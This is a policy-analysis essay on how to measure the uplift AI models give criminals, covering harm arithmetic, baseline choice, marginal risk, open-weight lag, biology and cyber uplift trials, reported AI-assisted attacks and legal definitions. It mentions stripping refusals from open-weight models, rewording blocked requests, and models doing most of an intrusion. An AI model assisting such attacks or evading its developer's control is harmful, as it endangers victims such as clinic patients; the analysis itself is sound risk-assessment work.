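expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × average severity of a success

Suppose criminals make 200 ransomware attempts on clinics each year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A model that doubles either the success rate or the number of attempts, and changes nothing else, doubles the expected harm. If a model increases attempts by half, doubles the success rate and makes each success 20 per cent more damaging, it multiplies the expected harm by 1.5 × 2 × 1.2, or 3.6.

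Speed and cost mostly affect the number of attempts. A gang that cuts the time for each attack from ten days to five can make 73 attacks a year instead of about 36. Cheaper attacks also make it profitable to extort small clinics whose ransoms would not previously have covered the cost.

A study that measures only success rates can miss a large increase in crime. Suppose 100 skilled attackers succeed 20 per cent of the time. A new model does not raise their success rate, but it leads 400 novices to try, and 5 per cent of them succeed. The number of successful attacks doubles from 20 to 40, while the average success rate falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

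*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates several such factors for each of a set of attacks, including ransomware against a small business. It makes one set of estimates for a world where attackers make no significant use of AI and another for a world where they all use it fully, then compares the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the estimates without AI come largely from historical rates and incident reports. The estimates with AI depend more on expert judgement because there is much less history to consult.

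### Help with one step of several

Most serious crimes take several steps, and a model may help with only one. Suppose an attack has four steps, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. His overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If a model raises his chance at one step to 90 per cent, his overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11.25 per cent.

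The model has multiplied the attacker's overall chance of success by 1.8, the same factor as at the step it helped with, but it added 40 percentage points at that step and only five to the whole attack. A test of one step can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also make the model look less dangerous than it is if the model helps with the other steps too. With a 90 per cent chance at each of the four steps, the attacker succeeds 66 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often as without the model.

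The effect also depends on how hard the remaining steps are. If the attacker had only a 1 per cent chance of completing one of them, the same help would raise his overall chance from 0.125 to 0.225 per cent. The ratio is still 1.8, but the model adds only one success per 1,000 attempts. In the clinic case, by contrast, the model did the step that the man couldn't manage himself.

The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. If he can try each step three times, his overall chance of success is 59 per cent without the model, and help with one step raises it only to 67 per cent. So a model's help matters less to someone who can practise in private than to someone whose first mistake gets him arrested.

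### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a new model gives a novice a 40 per cent chance of getting a piece of ransomware to work, and his chances with other help are as follows:

| What he would otherwise use | His chance without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | +39 points | 40 |
| Web search | 10% | +30 points | 4 |
| The tools of 2023 | 16% | +24 points | 2.5 |
| The best open-weight model | 32% | +8 points | 1.25 |
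| A rival company's closed model | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| A hired expert | 80% | −40 points | 0.5 |

The model is the same in every row, but depending on the baseline it chose, a company could report that the model made the novice 40 times as likely to succeed or that it made no difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

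Almost every criminal has some tools, so a baseline of no tools mostly measures what the model can do. Web search is a more realistic baseline, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of AI help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction typically use it. But it has become a less clean comparison since search engines started putting AI-written answers above their results. A baseline of the tools available in a fixed year avoids this problem because it doesn't change, but over time it becomes a worse measure of what a criminal could do today.

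For a user who gives up easily, a rival's model that can repair ransomware but refuses nine in ten such requests is a poor substitute. An open-weight model is a more dependable substitute because users can remove its refusals.

A model can still be harmful even if an expert would have helped the user more. Experts cost money and may refuse or call the police, so most novices would never have had one. Comparing a model with an expert is useful for showing whether it can replace one, but it measures the model's uplift only for people who could have hired the expert.

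### The marginal-risk framework

Regulators of nuclear power and transport already compared new risks with existing ones before the idea entered the debate about AI, largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). At the time, some researchers warned that open-weight models could give out accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought such disputes were hard to resolve because people had not said what they were comparing the models with.

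They defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open-weight models relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. To assess it for a particular kind of misuse, they proposed six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
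4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded only that the studies could not by themselves show that open-weight models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

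Under this framework, marginal risk differs by crime. Kapoor and colleagues considered it substantial for fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 of them, but open-weight models let people with no editing skills make such images of a particular person, and defending against this seemed hard. The researchers considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

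Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to find flaws. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but that access doesn't help a user who is still waiting for an update.

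Marginal risk is broader than marginal uplift because it also counts the help a model gives defenders. If a model enables 40 more attacks on clinics each year but also helps clinics stop 30, it adds ten attacks overall. A government deciding whether to restrict the model should count both effects. But a patient whose clinic was hit in one of the 40 attacks can still complain that the model helped the attacker.

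Five months after Kapoor and colleagues published their framework, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA compared open-weight models with other existing technologies, including closed models and smaller AI models. It acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

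NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights. According to the Benton Institute's summary, it called for officials to keep gathering evidence, including on how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and did not rule out later restrictions. When marginal risk is this hard to measure, policy depends heavily on who has to prove it. NTIA's approach in effect puts the burden on those who want restrictions. If developers instead had to show that a release added little risk, the same evidence could lead to the opposite policy.

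### When the baseline moves

A baseline that includes AI models already on the market rises whenever someone releases a better one. Suppose novices succeed at an attack 5 per cent of the time with pre-AI tools. Ten companies then release models one after another, and each adds three percentage points to the success rate. Every company can truthfully say that its model added only three points to the baseline. After the tenth release, novices succeed 35 per cent of the time, seven times as often as at the start.

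If regulators instead hold the baseline at 5 per cent, the tenth company's model has an uplift of 30 points. That company can fairly object that novices could already get 27 of those points from the ninth company's model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a choice between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that with a post-AI baseline each model can look safe enough while the total danger becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high, but it doesn't insist on either baseline.

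Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems because other people are building them too. One commenter replied that with three to ten leading developers, each developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply to that comment gave the example of three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2 per cent. With only two developers it would be 96 per cent, so the third adds just 3.2 percentage points, even though it is 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe itself.

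The response is right about a single catastrophe that any one developer could cause, which resembles the merging fires that would each have burned down the house. The problem is less severe for crimes like the clinic attack, because the harm from separate attacks adds up. If three models each enable 100 attacks that would not otherwise have happened, there are 300 more attacks, and each model's marginal contribution is 100. That contribution shrinks only if the same criminals would have switched to another model.

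The most doubtful baseline is a competitor's model with weak safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines safety policies that may let a company relax its own safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The companies reason that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help from the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know whether people can, because it would have to judge both what the other model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies find it hard to assess even their own models.

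A company that relaxed its safeguards would also expose more people to a risky model. Suppose a careless company has one million users and a careful one has 500 million. Many people tempted to misuse a model will try the one they already have and give up if it refuses. If the careful company adopts the careless one's weaker safeguards, it makes misuse easier for these people, even though they could already have switched. Williams and colleagues add that someone could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

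They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators use a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. But that standard gets stricter as the best systems improve, whereas a company that compares itself with its most careless competitor has a standard that loosens as others get worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an even worse possibility, in which companies also compare themselves with the models they expect competitors to release, and each behaves recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

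The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline should depend on the decision being made. A fixed baseline is better for deciding how much danger a society will accept, because it shows how far the total has risen. A moving baseline is better for estimating what withholding one model would achieve. But if a moving baseline includes whatever competitors carelessly allow, every developer can use the others' carelessness as an excuse, much as two careless developers could each argue under the but-for test that the harm would have happened anyway because of the other.

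A company can fix or withdraw a closed model within hours, so a dangerous one may be part of the baseline only briefly, but an open-weight model stays in it permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore objects to judging each open-weight release by how much it adds to the previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". A developer that later releases a closed model can reasonably point to help that is already permanently available, but the developer that made that help permanent should compare its release with what was available before it. Even that comparison may miss later harm, because users can keep modifying an open-weight model after its developer has tested it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

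### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long a new ability is available only from companies that can monitor its use. Researchers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests and finding how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put open-weight models 93 days behind closed ones in general ability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year.

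Hacking ability is more relevant to the clinic case, and the lag there seems to be longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between closed models released in March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

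The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. A likely explanation is that some developers of open-weight models train them, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. If so, the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle a criminal's own broken code.

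Because of the lag, a model's uplift over open-weight models can disappear without any change to the model. Suppose the developer in the clinic case released its model in January with a new ability to repair ransomware, and an open-weight model matched it in August. If the man attacked the clinic in February, he could not have downloaded an equally capable model. If he attacked in September, he could have downloaded one, so by this measure the developer's model gave him little or no uplift, even though the developer's filter was just as careless as in February.

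But an equal test score doesn't mean this man could have got equal help. The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one took up to a year to match the best. He could have paid a company to run a larger model, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models their customers use and might help monitor them. However, someone may already have removed an open-weight model's refusals and shared the result. For a man who wants ransomware, that copy could be more useful than a much better closed model that keeps refusing his requests.

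## What experiments and attack reports show about uplift

To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. If the researchers assign participants at random, the groups should be similar on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. Nobody can run this experiment on real criminals, so the participants are mostly students and professionals who attempt harmless or incomplete versions of dangerous tasks.

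Most of these experiments concern biological weapons. One reason, given in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), is that the effects of a virus could spread far beyond the first target. The clinic's patient would find much less research on ransomware, so her experts would have to explain which of the biology results apply to it.

### Written plans

Two studies from early 2024 found little or no uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model, and experts scored the plans. RAND concluded that the models of the time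 "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The researchers warned that, because there were so few teams, one unusually able member could change the result (quoted in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*).

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people and had them work alone. Fifty biology experts with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and half of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and not large enough to be conclusive.

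A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI had measured many outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely, so it applied a correction that set a stricter threshold for each one. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics thought the correction inappropriate. Without it, the experts' overall gain in accuracy would have counted as significant. Walsh also pointed out that OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat.

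A year later the models were much better. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. People with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42 per cent, or 1.7 times the internet-only score.

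The 2.53 figure is imprecise because Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both averages. If those margins describe uncertainty about the averages, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 against 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 against 12). The figure also compares marks rather than successful attacks. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made critical failures. If a single critical failure is enough to stop an attack, nobody in either group would have succeeded. Still, Anthropic says that people using its Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures, so the models removed some obstacles.

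Few other developers were running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic has since run a virology trial for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the company's results, average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 in the condition that used Mythos Preview as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio between the highest and lowest scores is again about 2.5, but the task was different, so this doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

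The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect on a narrower task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory instructions for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that tests in a real laboratory have shown that model-written instructions can work. Those tests are better evidence than a grader's opinion of a plan, but a beginner may still be unable to follow workable instructions.

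### Laboratory work

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet,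 and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff assessing the work didn't know who had used a model. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure was whether people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the data roughly fit any true effect from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

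Other measures were more favourable to the models. In a task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished the task about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, that group was ahead at 21.

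After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any benefit at about 86 per cent. A method chosen after seeing results is less reliable than one registered in advance, because researchers can come to favour whichever analysis gives a clearer answer. But the consistent lead at intermediate steps makes a modest benefit more believable.

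Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The true rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A developer could accurately tell a jury that the largest laboratory trial found no significant uplift, but would mislead the jury by adding that the trial had ruled uplift out.

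Transformer also reports that the AI Security Institute found in internal studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That alone doesn't establish uplift. In Anthropic's pilot, the people without Claude succeeded too, and if the pilot had not included them, the results would have looked like evidence that Claude had made the difference.

### Work on a computer

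In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on tasks that needed no laboratory. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

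Zhang and colleagues reported that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label that interval an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right and is higher here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, so people with models gave about 3.4 times as many correct answers. Models gave no gain on one of the eight sets of tasks.

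Zhang and colleagues could also compare novices using models with experts using only the internet on four sets of tasks, and the novices did better on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices generally had ample time, so the experts might have done much better with as much time. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on one set early.

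These results may be a better guide to ransomware than the laboratory trial is, because repaired code is ready to run, while a person with good laboratory instructions still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. But the man in the clinic case still had to get into the clinic's network and collect a ransom, and a biology questionnaire doesn't measure the ability to do either.

Controlled studies of novice hackers are much rarer. The AI Security Institute commissioned one, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, because researchers knew little about how far AI helps attackers who aren't experts. In this randomised trial, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The clinic's patient would want to know how the least skilled participants did on tasks like repairing code. AI could have helped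 people at the man's skill level much more or much less than an average across all participants and challenges suggests.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI system to attempt challenges from a national competition. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The study can't measure uplift because it had only one participant and no comparison group, but it illustrates how a beginner might use such a tool.

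Meanwhile, the models need less and less help from their users. In December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. The test measured the models' own ability, not what a novice could do with them. But if a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, a user's lack of skill matters much less, and a trial that ended in January 2026 will understate what a novice can now do.

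### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Small teams | Attack plan | No measurable difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Questions about creating a threat | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10; not significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 63% of the marks, against 25% |
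| AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Laboratory instructions | Almost five times as likely to be feasible |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Over 17% correct, against about 5% |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory trial measured finished work, while Anthropic's planning result is based on marks, and a plan can earn most of the marks yet contain a mistake that makes the experiment fail. Even if the two measures were equivalent, the trial wouldn't refute Anthropic's result, because the trial's confidence interval includes a ratio of 2.5.

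Written advice is also a poor way to teach some skills. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models gave people usable instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for another. People with access to models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

High scores on tests of the models alone are therefore a poor guide to uplift. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows AI systems quickly approaching perfect marks on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, well above human experts. If users could easily gain such knowledge from the models, many more people in the laboratory trial would have finished. The AI Security Institute found that models are now up to 90 per cent better than human experts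 at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, which is closer to the help the man needed with his code. But that result does not compare the models with the help a beginner would otherwise have had.

An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may waste a week on it. In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students. But the experts also had a version of GPT-4 without guardrails, as DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) notes, so their larger gain may be partly due to the lack of refusals.

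Many participants also used the models badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although beginners can find it much easier to provide a photograph than a description. The group had received only four hours of training, and those who used models more were not noticeably more successful. A criminal who practises for months might get more out of the same model. The clinic's patient has the logs, so her experts can see how skilfully the man used the model.

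Trials take so long that the models they test are usually out of date by publication. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. This delay is a serious weakness for a regulator deciding whether to allow next month's release, but it may not matter in a lawsuit about a past crime, because the relevant model is the one the criminal used. If the man used a model from the laboratory trial to attack the clinic in August 2025, testing a stronger model from 2026 would not show how much help was available to him.

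The studies also differed in their safeguards. Anthropic removed them for its planning trial, and the laboratory trial used models without the separate filters that block dangerous requests. These trials therefore measured what the models could do, which may be more than the public could get from them. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, but 89.6 per cent still reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

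These biology trials compared people who had access to a model with people who didn't. The patient's complaint is that the developer's filter was poor, so to show breach causation she needs a comparison between that filter and a reasonable one, which none of the trials made. A trial designed for her case would give one group the model with the filter the developer actually used and another group the same model with a reasonable filter. It would then count how many people in each group got their code working, including those who reworded a blocked request or opened a new account.

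### Reports of real attacks

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using hacking software originally built for security testing, and ran it with cheap open-weight models or with models they accessed through illegal resellers. Compared with human attackers without these tools, the software and models together worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale.

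The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it said the software contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the uplift is mainly in speed, cost and the number of attempts.

But the man in the clinic case couldn't program, so a capability that any experienced gang already had could have been new to him. A developer therefore can't use the NCSC's finding to show that its model made no difference to this attack. The finding is more useful for arguing that he could have found help elsewhere, which is easier to believe if criminals were already using cheap open-weight models successfully.

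The timing of the NCSC's report also shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise. A developer that had taken the earlier lack of attacks as proof that its model was safe would soon have had to reconsider.

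Attack reports have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many attacks there would have been that autumn without AI, or how many of the same criminals would have used older tools. The NCSC described the current AI-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so investigators probably miss more of the quiet ones. These reports are better evidence of foreseeability than of causation. After November 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect criminals to use AI to attack ordinary organisations.

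Developers can see what an attacker asked the model, which victims usually can't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. That share doesn't measure uplift, because a state-backed group could have paid people to do much of the same work, though more slowly and at greater cost.

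An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, is closer to the clinic case. It described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demanded money to keep it private. Another user created ransomware with Claude and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired the important parts of the program without Claude's help.

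That judgement is unusually direct evidence of uplift for one person, because it rests on what the seller asked for and could not do alone. But the company's own investigators made it, and they could not observe what the seller would have done with a rival's model or a more capable partner. Developers also report only the misuse they detect and choose to publish, so their reports can't show how often users could not have caused harm without a model. A company with poor monitoring will have fewer cases to report, and the developer of an open-weight model may have none, even if many criminals use the model.

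## How laws and company policies define enough help to count

A trial can estimate how much a model raises people's chances of success, but someone has to decide how large an increase matters. Legislatures have mostly used adverbs such as "materially" and "significantly". None of the main American or European definitions gives a number or uses the phrase "substantially easier". The closest wording is in an amendment that a member of Congress proposed in June 2026, which in the House Rules Committee's copy covers AI with the potential to "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.

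Anyone applying such a test needs to know whose ability the model must raise, by how much, and compared with what. Few of the texts specify all three.

### Two versions of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill's central test had changed a good deal in the five months between its first committee hearings and its passage.

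The March version of the bill concerned models with a "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), this meant an ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or one that performed about as well.

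This is the closest of the legal wordings to marginal uplift, because it compares a crime committed with the model to the same crime without it. The comparison removes access to "a covered model", which on a natural reading means every model of that class, not only the developer's own. A developer therefore could not have escaped the definition by pointing out that a rival's equally powerful model would have given the same help.

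It was hard to apply because developers had to decide whether they could rule out a hazardous capability before they started training, when there was no model to test. They also had to allow for changes that outside experts might make to the model later, so an open-weight developer had to consider what people could do with the model after training away its refusals.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped the comparison. It applied to critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. It didn't define "materially". Under this wording, whether a harm counts depends on what the model contributed, not on what the criminal would have done otherwise, so the test is closer to Wright's test of causation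 than to the but-for test. If a model wrote the crucial part of an attack, it materially enabled the attack even if another model would have written the same thing.

An exception restored the comparison with what people could find for themselves. A harm did not count if it resulted from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without using such a model. The exception covered only information, so other kinds of help had no baseline.

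### Barriers to entry and expert-level help

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety information about powerful general-purpose models, which it defined partly by their dangerous abilities. One such ability was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

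The order at least specified that the model had to help non-experts, so one that only made experts faster would not have met this part of the definition. But it set no baseline for comparison, and it left open whether a model lowers the barrier if it removes one obstacle and leaves several others in place. It also counted a model's abilities even if the developer had added safeguards, which makes sense for a reporting rule. But a victim who complains about a poor filter has to prove what people could get from the model as the developer offered it.

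California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

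"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not how much difference it makes. The term covers expert-level advice to a professional virologist who may have needed none of it, but excludes merely competent advice to a beginner, even though that may be exactly what the beginner lacked. The distinction matters because, in the laboratory trial of novices, good advice often did not lead to finished work.

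In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck considers SB 53's "expert-level assistance" a lower bar than a requirement that the model "materially enable" the harm. That seems only partly right, because SB 53 also requires a material contribution to a catastrophe. A model that gave expert answers of no practical use would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

### Assistance that is "not publicly available"

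The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led in July 2026, borrowed much of SB 53's definition. But it replaced "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available", and added cyber weapons to the list without defining them.

Read literally, the new phrase excludes any help from a model that everyone can use, because that help is itself publicly available. The sponsors evidently meant help that people couldn't get elsewhere, since their summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), has "not otherwise publicly available". Even with "otherwise" added, it's unclear whether help from a competitor's model counts as available elsewhere. If it does, a dangerous ability would stop counting as soon as two companies offered it, because each could point to the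 other.

A separate exception in the same bill avoids this problem for information. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Information therefore doesn't count as public just because another company's chatbot provides it. The bill would be clearer if it used the same baseline for assistance.

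The bill's wording may change again. Trahan released a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. In early December the bill was one of three serious federal bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and Congress had passed none of them.

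Even a better-worded definition would need a test that everyone accepts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and weapons abilities. The framework would have a government body develop these methods later, together with the companies it was measuring. The critique adds that officials still have not settled which cyber incidents are serious enough to report, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them.

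### New York's clause on intervening criminals

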